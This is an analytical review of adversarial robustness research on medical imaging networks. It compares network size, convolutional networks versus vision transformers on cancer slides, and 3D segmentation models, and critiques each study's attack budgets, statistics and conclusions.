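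One row of this table is probably wrong. The four ResNets' mean clean accuracies on OCT match those on dermoscopy to two decimal places, although the standard deviations differ. Four matches by chance are very unlikely, so somebody probably copied one set over the other. An average over ten runs of the 300 dermoscopy images must be a multiple of 1/30 of a percentage point, and all four duplicated means are. Averages over the 600 OCT images can also fall halfway between those multiples, as many of the OCT attack scores do. The duplicated means therefore probably belong to dermoscopy, which would leave the ResNets' clean accuracy on OCT unknown. The lead author repeated the same four means a year later in a doctoral thesis (Rodriguez (2023), in *Toward Security and Privacy Enhanced Deep Neural Networks*).

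### A budget chosen after the results were in

Rodriguez and colleagues tested budgets (ε) from 0.01 to 10, but their table gives results for only one per dataset. They chose the budget with the widest gap between the most and least robust networks.

Suppose a hypothetical network A starts misclassifying each image at some budget between 1 and 3 grey levels, with these breaking points spread evenly over that range. Network B fails on each image at half the budget A does, so its breaking points lie between 0.5 and 1.5 levels. At a budget of 0.5, both networks are 100% accurate, and at 3 both are at zero. At 1.5, A is 75% accurate and B is at zero. A study that reported only the results at 1.5 would show a gap of 75 points, although A tolerates only twice as much change as B.

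The 87.5-point gap on chest X-rays reflects a real difference in robustness, because CBR-LargeT's ten models differ little from each other and no choice of budget could produce a gap that large between equally robust networks. But the size of the gap can't be compared with gaps from other studies, or even across these three datasets, because their budgets differ by a factor of 20. Fixing the budgets in advance would avoid this problem, as would reporting the ε at which each network's accuracy falls to half.

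For dermoscopy, the margin was widest at a perturbation size of a tenth of a grey level. (Rodriguez's thesis reports the same dermoscopy scores under the label ε = 0.2.) Saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would normally erase a change that small. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the software had loaded the image, so the attack in this row is less plausible than those in the other two.

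### Whether size explains the difference

CBR-LargeT is the shallowest of the five networks, but it isn't necessarily the smallest. Its convolutional layers have

$$49 \times (3 \cdot 32 + 32 \cdot 64 + 64 \cdot 128 + 128 \cdot 256 + 256 \cdot 512) \approx 8.5 \text{ million}$$

weights, where 49 is the number of pixels in a 7 × 7 filter. ResNet-50 has about 25 million. Rodriguez and colleagues don't give counts for the shorter ResNets, but one with eight layers could easily have fewer than 8.5 million. If it does, then CBR-LargeT beat a smaller network by 73 points on chest X-rays.

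CBR-LargeT also has no skip connections, pools after every convolution and uses larger filters than most ResNet layers. Any of these differences could affect robustness, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of depth.

The four ResNets are a better test because they share a design. ResNet-8 was the most robust of the four under PGD on all three datasets in 2022. Its lead over ResNet-50 was 14.2 points on chest X-rays, 9.7 on dermoscopy and 19.7 on OCT. If the ten runs are independent, those leads are about 4.5, 1.7 and 4.3 standard errors, so the dermoscopy lead could be chance. The trend disappears beyond 20 layers. ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-20 on dermoscopy and OCT, and it was the most robust of the four under FGSM on OCT. The team's reported "inverse relationship" between complexity and robustness is mostly a contrast between CBR-LargeT and the other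 networks, with a smaller advantage for ResNet-8.

The team's explanation relies on saliency maps and two-dimensional projections of the networks' internal features. The saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, were concentrated on the relevant anatomy for CBR-LargeT and scattered for ResNet-50. The projections put ResNet-50's images closer to the boundary between classes. Neither is strong evidence, because the saliency maps come from a handful of examples and distances in such a projection don't measure how much an image's pixels must change to change the network's answer.

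Rodriguez's thesis contains a counterexample to the first explanation. In its tests on small colour photographs, the saliency maps of a six-layer network and ResNet-50 looked similar for clean images, but the six-layer network was still more robust.

### The same experiment on photographs and digits

Medical tasks usually have few classes. To test whether that explained the result, Rodriguez repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits) with two, four and all ten classes, using a six-layer network instead of CBR-LargeT. In these 2023 results, each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD, in percent.

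| Images | ε | Six-layer network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 2 classes | 2 | 99.2 / 87.3 | 98.8 / 71.1 | 98.5 / 52.9 |
| CIFAR, 4 classes | 2 | 97.7 / 76.0 | 97.1 / 46.6 | 97.9 / 33.6 |
| CIFAR, 10 classes | 1 | 89.7 / 84.0 | 89.6 / 76.0 | 95.8 / 65.7 |
| MNIST, 2 classes | 10 | 99.7 / 97.6 | 99.6 / 90.7 | 99.6 / 97.3 |
| MNIST, 4 classes | 10 | 99.7 / 93.3 | 99.6 / 62.5 | 99.7 / 61.2 |
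| MNIST, 10 classes | 10 | 99.4 / 95.2 | 99.1 / 89.8 | 99.1 / 97.4 |

The photographs show the same pattern as the medical images, so its cause isn't specific to medical images. The pattern doesn't hold for the digits, where ResNet-8 was 7 to 8 points less robust than ResNet-50 with either two or ten classes, although their clean accuracies were almost equal. Assuming that smaller networks are more robust would have led to choosing the wrong ResNet in both cases.

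The results on the ten-class photographs also cast doubt on PGD, which overstated the robustness of the two shallowest networks. FGSM cut the six-layer network's accuracy to 76.4%, but PGD cut it only to 84.0%, even though PGD's twenty steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM's one. ResNet-8 was also less accurate under FGSM than under PGD. For each of the three deeper networks, accuracy under the two attacks differed by less than a percentage point. PGD may have targeted the least likely of the ten classes and missed easier errors.

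Gradient masking may also have affected the medical results, since Rodriguez and colleagues ran no gradient-free attack that could expose it. On chest X-rays, CBR-LargeT had almost the same accuracy under FGSM (88.8%) as under PGD (88.4%). This could happen if the network were nearly linear around each image, so that FGSM's single step was enough, or if its gradients gave both attacks poor directions.

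Rodriguez suggested in the thesis that smaller networks may give the attacker a smaller space to search, so that the attack misses the best perturbation. But the space was the same for every network, because ε and the number of pixels determine which perturbations are allowed and neither changed. If the attack did miss better perturbations on small networks, those networks would be less robust than they looked. Rodriguez proposed testing this by attacking the small networks with images made on the larger ones, but didn't run the test.

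### Size after adversarial training

In 2022 the team also adversarially trained the four ResNets, with budgets of 3 grey levels for X-rays, 1 for dermoscopy and 10 for OCT. They did not include CBR-LargeT, and they gave no standard deviations for the results. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD, in percent.

| Dataset | Test ε | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
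| Chest X-ray | 10 | 94.0 / 82.1 | 88.3 / 74.1 | 84.9 / 73.0 | 89.9 / 61.1 |
| Dermoscopy | 1 | 88.1 / 82.4 | 89.6 / 74.5 | 88.0 / 80.0 | 89.6 / 74.9 |
| OCT | 4 | 78.1 / 47.3 | 71.0 / 62.6 | 62.8 / 57.1 | 88.7 / 68.0 |

Adversarial training affected robustness far more than network size did. On chest X-rays, ResNet-8 was 15% accurate under attacks of one grey level without adversarial training, and 82% accurate under attacks of ten grey levels with it.

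ResNet-8 had the highest robust accuracy on two datasets and the lowest on the third, OCT, where ResNet-50 scored 20.7 points higher. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the network with the highest clean accuracy is likely to be the most robust, and that the least complex one is the best choice when clean accuracies are similar. They fitted this rule to three datasets after seeing the scores, and it predicts only which network ranks first. ResNet-50 had the second-highest clean accuracy on chest X-rays but the lowest robust accuracy, as did ResNet-8 on OCT.

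### Later tests of the size hypothesis

No later experiment in medical imaging has varied size alone, but several from 2025 and 2026 contradict the simple version of the advice. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested four networks with fewer than a million parameters each on seven sets of medical images, including pneumonia X-rays, skin lesions and OCT scans. They trained each network on only 50 images per class, with five random seeds. Under PGD, averaged over budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, the most robust network kept 30% of its clean score, and that clean score was lower than its rivals' on most datasets. ZACH-ViT, which ranked first on clean images, kept 18%. Being small didn't protect these networks, though training on so few images may have weakened them.

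The smallest network also did badly on skin images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) trained five networks to separate benign from malignant lesions, with clean accuracies of 85% to 90%. They then attacked the networks at 4/255 with two of AutoAttack's four components, one gradient-based and one query-based. Four networks, including the compact MobileNetV2 and the much larger ResNet50, fell to between 0% and 0.3% accuracy. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, kept 12.7%. Because so many scores were at or near zero, this test can't show whether the smaller networks would have tolerated slightly larger changes than the others.

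After adversarial training, ConvNeXt's robust accuracy rose to 73.8%, while MobileNetV2's was 0.15%. DenseNet121 came second with 47.0%, although it has slightly fewer parameters than EfficientNet-B2, which reached 7.4%. So size doesn't explain the order here either. Some of the training also seems to have failed. EfficientNet-B2's accuracy was 46.5% on clean images, lower than it would get by calling every lesion benign, but 80.8% under FGSM. Neethunath and colleagues trained each network only once, so a second run might give quite different results.

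A deep network did best on brain MRI. Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, compared a 152-layer ResNeXt (a ResNet whose blocks contain many parallel paths) with two networks based on the 101-layer ResNet. Under white-box FGSM at ε = 0.03, or about 8 grey levels, the ResNeXt lost about 22% of its accuracy on full-sized images and still outperformed the others. Great depth therefore doesn't necessarily make a network fragile, but the ResNeXt's parallel paths may explain its result, and FGSM is a weak attack. In the study's transfer attacks, four of the seven surrogates were closely related to the two weaker networks, which put those two at a disadvantage.

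MobileNet's poor result in 2018 is easier to reconcile with Rodriguez and colleagues' work if "small" means shallow, because MobileNet has few parameters but many more layers than CBR-LargeT. The 2018 study also used transfer attacks rather than white-box ones, so the two studies measured different kinds of robustness.

Studies of everyday images include more networks, and their results also depend on what the researchers compare. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) found no correlation between parameter count and a measure of how far networks rely on robust features. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. However, that figure is an average that covers random perturbations, masks and common corruptions, none of which use the network's gradients.

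The clearest evidence comes from networks that their developers had hardened against attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Three XCiT models with 26, 46 and 104 million parameters have clean accuracies within 1.3 points of each other, but their robust accuracies rise with size, from 43.1% to 47.0% to 49.6%. Design can matter more than size when comparing different families, since a ConvNeXt with 29 million parameters reaches 50.1%, slightly above the largest XCiT.

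## Convolutional networks and vision transformers on cancer slides

Convolutional networks (CNNs) dominated medical imaging when vision transformers (ViTs) appeared as an alternative in late 2020. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) tested a 50-layer ResNet, a standard CNN, against a ViT on microscope slides of kidney and stomach cancer. The two models had nearly equal AUROCs on clean images, but tiny perturbations severely degraded the ResNet's kidney diagnoses and did much less harm to the ViT's. The team concluded that large-scale AI systems in pathology should rely on ViTs rather than CNNs.

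The robustness gap is convincing at the budgets tested in the study, but the advice goes too far. An adversarially trained ResNet in the same study beat the ordinary ViT on kidney slides, and tests on photographs suggest that the gap closes at only slightly larger budgets.

A ResNet passes small filters over the image, so its early layers combine only nearby pixels, and only later layers combine information from distant regions. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and uses self-attention to relate every patch to every other from the first layer on.

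### Kidney and stomach cancer

The kidney networks trained on 897 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public US collection, to distinguish the clear cell, papillary and chromophobe subtypes of carcinoma. They were tested on 249 patients from Aachen, Germany. The stomach networks trained on 191 patients from the same atlas to distinguish intestinal from diffuse cancer, and were tested on 249 patients from Bern, Switzerland. Because the test slides came from other hospitals, equal clean scores are better evidence of equal accuracy here than they would be on a random split of one collection.

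A whole slide is too large for these networks, so the team took 100 random tiles from each slide, each about a quarter of a millimetre wide. Nobody had outlined the tumours, so the team labelled each training tile with its slide's diagnosis. A patient's score was the average of their tiles' scores. The team trained every network five times.

The 2022 kidney results below are mean AUROCs over patients, on clean data and under white-box PGD attacks. The networks in the bottom two rows were adversarially trained with PGD at ε = 0.0015.

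| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ViT | ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet | adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| ViT | adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

With ordinary training, the two models' clean scores differ by 0.002 (p = 0.98), but the robustness gap is 0.398 at an attack budget of ε = 0.0015, which is about 0.4 of a grey level if intensities run from 0 to 1. At the smallest budget, the ViT's lead could be chance (p = 0.06), although the paper calls it significant. The p-values come from comparing five training runs of each model on the same patients. At the larger budgets, a lucky training run is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the p-values don't measure how much the gap would vary with different patients.

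The stomach networks had lower clean AUROCs, at 0.782 for the ResNet and 0.768 for the ViT in 2022. PGD reduced the ResNet's AUROC to 0.380, 0.029 and 0.000 at the three budgets. An AUROC of zero means that the network ranked every pair of patients with different subtypes in the wrong order. The low clean score suggests that many cases were already close to the decision boundary, which would make them easy to push across. The ViT was again more robust at all three budgets (p ≤ 0.01).

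### Six attacks on 450 tiles

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also ran six attacks on 450 random kidney tiles, counting an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction. They added BiT, a ResNet-50 variant with more parameters and more pretraining data, to check whether the ViT was robust because of its size or pretraining. Each cell below lists the 2022 success rates in percent for the ResNet, BiT and the ViT, in that order, all with ordinary training.

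| Attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.3 / 16.4 / 2.2 | 32.7 / 35.6 / 6.4 | 46.0 / 46.0 / 12.9 | 64.2 / 62.0 / 55.1 |
| PGD | 14.4 / 16.2 / 2.2 | 34.7 / 33.8 / 7.3 | 50.2 / 45.6 / 14.4 | 64.0 / 63.3 / 60.9 |
| Square Attack | 5.8 / 2.2 / 0.6 | 13.6 / 7.6 / 2.0 | 24.0 / 15.8 / 3.1 | 54.9 / 58.0 / 55.8 |
| FAB | 12.7 / 19.8 / 2.0 | 29.8 / 43.6 / 6.0 | 44.4 / 56.4 / 12.0 | 52.0 / 58.0 / 55.1 |
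| AutoAttack | 13.6 / 19.8 / 2.0 | 33.1 / 44.4 / 6.4 | 48.7 / 56.9 / 13.3 | 54.9 / 58.0 / 55.8 |

Four of these five attacks succeeded about as often against the ViT at ε = 0.0015 as against the ResNet at ε = 0.00025. PGD, for example, succeeded 14.4% of the time in both cases. The ViT therefore tolerated roughly six times as much change to the image, a large advantage but well short of the "orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract.

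BiT was far more vulnerable than the ViT at all three small budgets. It did worse than the ResNet under FAB and AutoAttack but better under Square Attack. More pretraining data alone evidently doesn't make a CNN robust. The control is weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because one extra CNN can't show how robustness changes with the number of parameters.

The sixth attack, AdvDrop, removes fine detail instead of adding noise and has its own strength scale. Its results are hard to trust because its success rate against the ResNet in 2022 fell from 68.7% to 55.8% as the strength rose from 20 to 60. A stronger attack should do at least as well as a weaker one.

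At ε = 0.1, the gap between the ResNet and the ViT nearly disappears, with AutoAttack success rates of 54.9% and 55.8%. Both rates look too low, since a perturbation of 25 grey levels normally defeats an undefended network on almost every image. Strangely, AutoAttack also did worse against the ResNet than single-step FGSM, which reached 64.2%.

The way the attacks handle misclassified tiles could explain both oddities. Croce and Hein defined adversarial examples only for images that the model classifies correctly. If AutoAttack skips tiles that the model already gets wrong, their predictions can't change and they count as failed attacks, so AutoAttack's success rate can't exceed the model's clean accuracy on single tiles. Usual implementations of FGSM and PGD perturb every tile and can change a wrong prediction into another wrong one or into the right one.

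The numbers fit this explanation. At ε = 0.1, Square Attack and AutoAttack have the same success rate on each of the three networks, as they would if both had succeeded on every tile available to them. A clean accuracy of about 55% is also plausible for single tiles, since a random tile may contain no tumour.

On this reading, 247 of the 450 tiles were open to attack on the ResNet and 251 on the ViT. At ε = 0.0015, AutoAttack fooled the ResNet on 219 of its 247 (89%) and the ViT on 60 of its 251 (24%). At ε = 0.1, it fooled both networks on every such tile. The published percentages would then understate the ViT's advantage at small ε and make both networks look partly robust at ε = 0.1, when neither was.

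AutoAttack may also have been weaker here than usual, because its standard targeted loss needs at least four logits and the kidney task has only three classes. The paper lists the components of its AutoAttack as PGD, FAB and Square Attack, without further detail.

### What a doctor could see

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues (2022) gave little weight to the results at ε = 0.1 because they put that attack strength at the threshold of human perception. Their own observer study doesn't quite support this. They attacked three kidney tiles with PGD at 50 strengths between 0 and 0.5, and a doctor who didn't know the strengths judged whether each image contained visible noise. The estimated detection thresholds were ε = 0.19 (about 48 grey levels) for noise computed on the ResNet and 0.13 (about 33 grey levels) for noise computed on the ViT, both above 0.1.

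A threshold based on one doctor and three tiles isn't reliable, and someone who could compare each tile with the original would probably notice the noise at a much lower level. The ViT's threshold may be lower because its noise followed the edges of the patches, which gave it a more regular pattern.

In an earlier study, *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attack changes a pathologist's diagnosis. They trained an 18-layer ResNet to detect tumour cells in breast tissue, with a clean AUROC of 0.96. Changes of at most half a grey level made it misclassify every time. They then showed a pathologist two copies each of 20 tumour images and their successfully attacked versions. The pathologist found tumour in 17 of the 20 originals in one set of copies and 18 in the other, and in 18 of the 20 attacked images both times.

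### The missing budgets

The 2022 slide study includes no results for ε between 0.0015 and 0.1, a range that contains common budgets such as 4/255 (about 0.016). If the ViT's sixfold advantage held for larger changes, AutoAttack would fool it on about 89% of the open tiles at ε = 0.009, or 2.3 grey levels.

Tests on everyday photographs cover part of the missing range. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, attacked several public networks with PGD. Two of them, a ViT and a ResNet-50, had similar accuracies on the ImageNet test photographs (76.7% and 76.1%). The 2021 success rates below are the percentage of all attacked images that the network misclassified, including those it already misclassified without an attack (14.4% for the ViT and 7.0% for the ResNet).

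| Budget in grey levels | ε | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 29.2% | 35.8% | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0012 | 68.3% | 86.3% | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0020 | 87.1% | 97.9% | 10.8 |
| 1 | 0.0039 | 96.8% | 99.5% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.0118 | 99.5% | 100% | 0.5 |

The gap on photographs is widest at 0.3 grey levels and almost gone at 1 grey level. The slide study's budget of 0.0015 is 0.38 grey levels, which is close to that peak. Slides may not behave like photographs, and the ViT held up much better on slides at that budget than it did on photographs. But its advantage must end before ε = 0.1, and 4/255 may well be past that point.

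Results from another pair of networks support this. In 2021, Bai, Mei and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small ViT, to clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8% on ImageNet (*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*). Both scored 0% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

### Smaller gradients and tighter clusters

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues offered two main explanations for the ViT's robustness. The ViT's gradients were consistently smaller than the ResNet's, and its internal representations of the cancer subtypes formed tighter, more widely separated clusters.

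Small gradients can mean that the output really changes slowly as the pixels change, which is what robustness to small perturbations requires. They can also mean only that the network is very confident. For two classes, the formula for the cross-entropy gradient that Croce and Hein give reduces to

$$\nabla_x L = (1 - p)\,\nabla_x (z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}}),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right class and the $z$ terms are logits. Suppose that $p$ is 0.9 and somebody triples every logit. All the network's answers stay the same, but $p$ rises to 0.9986 and the gradient becomes about 24 times smaller. The network is no more robust than before.

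Small gradients wouldn't weaken FGSM or PGD, because both attacks use only the gradient's sign. The exception is a gradient so small that it rounds to zero, as it did for almost every pixel in one defended network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020. PGD was ineffective against that network until they divided the logits by a constant.

Gradient masking probably isn't the main reason for the ViT's results on slides. In 2022 tests at ε = 0.0015, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded on 24.0% of tiles against the ResNet and only 3.1% against the ViT. But Square Attack was much weaker than PGD against both networks, so these results don't rule out some gradient masking.

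The clusters are weaker evidence. The plots reduce hundreds of internal values to two and show only the 150 highest-scoring tiles, which the networks classified with the most confidence. The ViT's clusters also stayed more intact under attack, but at strengths that rarely changed its predictions, so this adds little to the robustness result.

Well-separated clusters of clean images offer limited reassurance about robustness, because later work shows that a tiny change can move an image's representation from one cluster to another. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) used gradients to alter medical images imperceptibly until a ViT's representation of one image matched that of a very different one. The method worked across several medical models and datasets.

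### After adversarial training

The strongest objection to the advice on ViTs is that the study's own adversarially trained ResNet had a higher AUROC under PGD than either ViT at every budget on kidney slides in 2022. At ε = 0.0015 it scored 0.932, against 0.906 for the adversarially trained ViT and 0.827 for the ordinary ViT. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet's clean AUROC by only 0.006.

Adversarial training with PGD also protected the ResNet from most of the other attacks. The team was wary of the method because it requires precise knowledge of the attack, and they had trained and tested with PGD at similar strengths. At ε = 0.0015, Square Attack succeeded on 2.0% of tiles against the adversarially trained ResNet and 3.1% against the ordinary ViT, while FAB succeeded on 6.7% and 12.0%, respectively. The adversarially trained ResNet had a lower rate than the ordinary ViT for all five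 attacks in the table above at all three small budgets. AdvDrop was the exception, since adversarial training did nothing to protect the ResNet from it.

ViTs still show some advantage when both networks get adversarial training. On stomach cancer, at the largest of the 2022 study's three attack budgets, the ResNet fell from 0.754 to 0.595 and the ViT from 0.737 to 0.657. On the kidney tiles, attacks succeeded less often against the ViT than against the ResNet in 17 of 23 comparisons. (The paper's text gives 9 of 24, which seems to count only the cases where the ViT also beat BiT.) At ε = 0.1, AutoAttack succeeded least often against BiT, at 47.6%. If that number is again just the clean accuracy on single tiles, BiT had the lowest rate because it was the least accurate.

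### Training recipes

The belief that ViTs are more robust came from tests on photographs. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), a small ViT kept 55.4% accuracy at ε = 0.001, while no CNN kept more than 30.0%. Bai and colleagues objected that the models in such comparisons differed in more than architecture. Researchers often compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a ViT with 86 million, and trained the two on different data, for different lengths of time and with different augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

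DeiT-S, which has about 22 million parameters, was a fairer comparison for the ResNet. In 2021, after 100 passes through the same training data, it kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, only 4.3 points more than the ResNet's 17.8%. The small ViT that kept 55.4% has essentially the same architecture as DeiT-S, which suggests that much of its robustness came from its training.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially with perturbations of up to 4/255 and tested them at the same limit. With its usual ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the ResNet reached 26.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.5% for DeiT-S. When they replaced ReLU with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use, the ResNet also reached 35.5%. Clean accuracies stayed within one percentage point of each other.

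They found much the same in 2021 with an attack that pastes textured patches over up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet 19.7%. The ResNet's accuracy rose to 49.1% when they trained it with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. DeiT-S had already been trained with CutMix.

The slide study has the same problem. Its ViT produces 768 internal values per image, as the 86-million-parameter version does, so it was probably more than three times the size of the ResNet. BiT is a CNN pretrained on more data than the ResNet, but it didn't use a transformer's activation function or augmentation.

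Unequal training recipes can also put ViTs at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues' first attempt at adversarial training gave DeiT-S about 4% accuracy under PGD, which rose to 44% when they introduced the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *MIMIR* that recent adversarial training methods designed for CNNs work less well on ViTs. The adversarially trained ViT's lower AUROC on kidney slides may therefore be due more to its training than to its transformer architecture.

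### Medical comparisons since 2022

Later medical studies disagree about which design is more robust. *Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images* found in 2024 that CNNs did better than ViTs of similar size on clean medical images and worse in its robustness tests. But the networks' clean scores weren't matched.

Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, compared two models with nearly equal clean accuracy and got the opposite of the 2022 result. Their ViT and ResNet-50 classified five skin conditions with clean accuracies of 94.4% and 94.2%. Under PGD, the ViT fell to 27.6% and the ResNet only to 70.0%. They attributed the ViT's larger drop to self-attention, which they argued makes it sensitive to small changes spread across the image.

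A simpler explanation is that the two networks faced different kinds of attack. Sadik and colleagues set out to test whether perturbations computed on the ViT transferred to CNNs. If the ResNet was scored on those perturbed images, the ViT faced a white-box attack and the ResNet an easier transfer attack. Sadik and colleagues don't make this clear, and they don't report ε. A score of 70% would be unusually high for an undefended ResNet under white-box PGD at a common budget, but it is about what a transfer attack would produce. In Benz and colleagues' 2021 tests at 16 grey levels, perturbations computed on a ViT fooled a ResNet-50 31.7% of the time. After adversarial training, Sadik and colleagues' ranking reversed, and the ViT scored 90.0% on attacked images while the ResNet scored 81.6%.

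Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero were more cautious about their own transformer, ZACH-ViT. It ranked best under PGD among the transformers they tested, but they wrote that their results don't support broad claims of adversarial robustness.

The slide study used only general-purpose attacks, so attacks designed for transformers could also change the ranking. Patch-Fool, for example, concentrates its changes on the patches that matter most to self-attention. *AMGAA*, a 2026 paper on such attacks, says that ViTs may be more vulnerable than CNNs to Patch-Fool, and that it is still disputed whether ViTs are consistently more robust.

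Transfer attacks on ViTs work best when the perturbations come from another ViT. In Benz and colleagues' 2021 tests, perturbations from CNNs fooled ViTs less than 20% of the time, but perturbations from one ViT fooled another 85% to 91% of the time. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found a similar weakness in medical imaging, where transfer attacks succeeded 91.1% to 93.4% of the time for ViTs and 72% to 82.4% for CNNs. Many of the foundation models that pathology groups now adapt are ViTs, so an attacker could easily find a suitable surrogate.

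## nnU-Net and ROG on ten 3D segmentation tasks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for networks that give one answer per image. Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez adapted it to networks that outline organs and tumours in 3D scans in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* (2021). They used it to compare nnU-Net, then one of the leading medical segmentation systems, with ROG ("robust generic"), a much smaller network of their own. They concluded that ROG was far more robust. But the two networks' clean scores match on only three of the ten tasks, and adversarial training probably accounts for most of the difference in robustness.

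The tasks come from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public competition that tests whether one method can handle many organs and diseases. It includes 2,633 CT and MRI volumes, with 30 to 750 patients per task. nnU-Net won by adjusting its own preprocessing, architecture and training to each dataset.

### What counts as a successful attack

Daza and colleagues rewrote AutoAttack's four attacks to calculate their losses voxel by voxel, because a segmentation model makes a separate prediction for each voxel, or almost 885,000 predictions for a block of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels.

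They also needed a new definition of success. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the answer is wrong, but almost every segmentation has some wrong voxels before anyone attacks it. Daza and colleagues counted an attack on a volume in task $i$ as successful if

$$\text{Dice}(x + \delta) < \mu_i / 2,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average Dice on that task's clean images.

An attack can do a lot of damage without meeting this threshold. If the clean average is 0.90, an attack has to push Dice below 0.45, so a fall to 0.50 does not count as a success. At a Dice of 0.50, a predicted liver of the right size would have half its voxels in the wrong place.

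It can also miss the loss of a whole tumour. Suppose a network scores 0.95 on the liver and 0.65 on its tumours, and the task's score is the average, 0.80. An attack that erases every tumour from the prediction but leaves the liver unchanged lowers the average to 0.475, still above the threshold of 0.40.

If $\mu_i$ is each model's own average, the threshold is also lower for the less accurate model, which favours that model. On lung tumours, nnU-Net's clean Dice in 2021 was 0.69 and ROG's was 0.36. An attack that left both at 0.25 would count as a success against nnU-Net but a failure against ROG. Most of the paper's results are average Dice scores under attack, which avoid these problems.

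### Which attacks worked

Daza and colleagues ran each attack separately on ROG after ordinary training. Their 2021 scores are Dice averaged over tasks, and the paper doesn't state the attack budget.

| Attack | Average Dice |
|---|---|
| None | 0.738 |
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy loss | 0.122 |
| AutoPGD, logit-ratio loss | 0.358 |
| FAB-T (targeted FAB) | 0.738 |
| Square Attack | 0.579 |

The two AutoPGD scores aren't directly comparable, because the logit-ratio loss doesn't work on tasks with a single structure to outline. The team's project page, BCV-Uniandes' *Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, lists the attack with this loss only for non-binary tasks.

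AutoPGD was a much stronger attack than plain PGD. In 2021, the area under ROG's curve of Dice against ε was 0.30 with AutoPGD and 0.48 with PGD. The raw area up to 16/255 couldn't exceed 0.063, so the team must have rescaled the ε axis, and the two figures are best read as average Dice over budgets from 0 to 16/255. The paper doesn't give plain PGD's step size, and a poorly chosen one may explain part of the difference.

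FAB-T found no adversarial examples. Daza and colleagues suspected that its method, which approximates the nearest decision boundary as flat, doesn't suit segmentation. Five iterations may also have been too few, since Croce and Hein use 100. Another possible reason is that an attack counted as successful only if it halved the Dice. FAB-T's score equals the clean score to four decimal places, as it would if the attack returned the original image whenever it failed to do that.

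Square Attack worked consistently but needed far more computation than the other attacks, because a random change can have so many positions and sizes in a 3D volume. It is slow even on 2D images. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reports an average time of 548 seconds on retinal photographs and 1,769 seconds on skin images.

### ROG and "free" adversarial training

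ROG arranges its processing units in a triangular lattice with four resolutions. Each unit exchanges results with units at the next higher and lower resolutions, which preserves fine detail while other parts of the network cover more of the scan. Longer lattices worked better for large structures and shorter ones for small structures, and Daza and colleagues chose a short one. ROG has 2.6 million parameters, about a tenth as many as UNet++, a variant of UNet. They chose swish, a smooth activation function, because smooth gradients help adversarial training.

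Adversarial training is expensive in 3D. With $K$ PGD steps per image, it takes roughly $K + 1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, because every step requires its own pass through the network. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, avoided most of this cost by using each pass twice:

1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to a small batch of images.
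2. Run the network forward and backward once, which gives the gradient of the loss for both the weights and the pixels.
3. Change the weights to lower the loss, and change the perturbation to raise it: $\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}(\delta + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon)$.
4. Repeat on the same batch $m$ times, then carry $\delta$ over to the next batch.

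They divided the number of passes through the dataset by $m$ to keep the total computation the same. Because $\delta$ starts at zero and each step has size ε, each pixel always changes by −ε, 0 or +ε.

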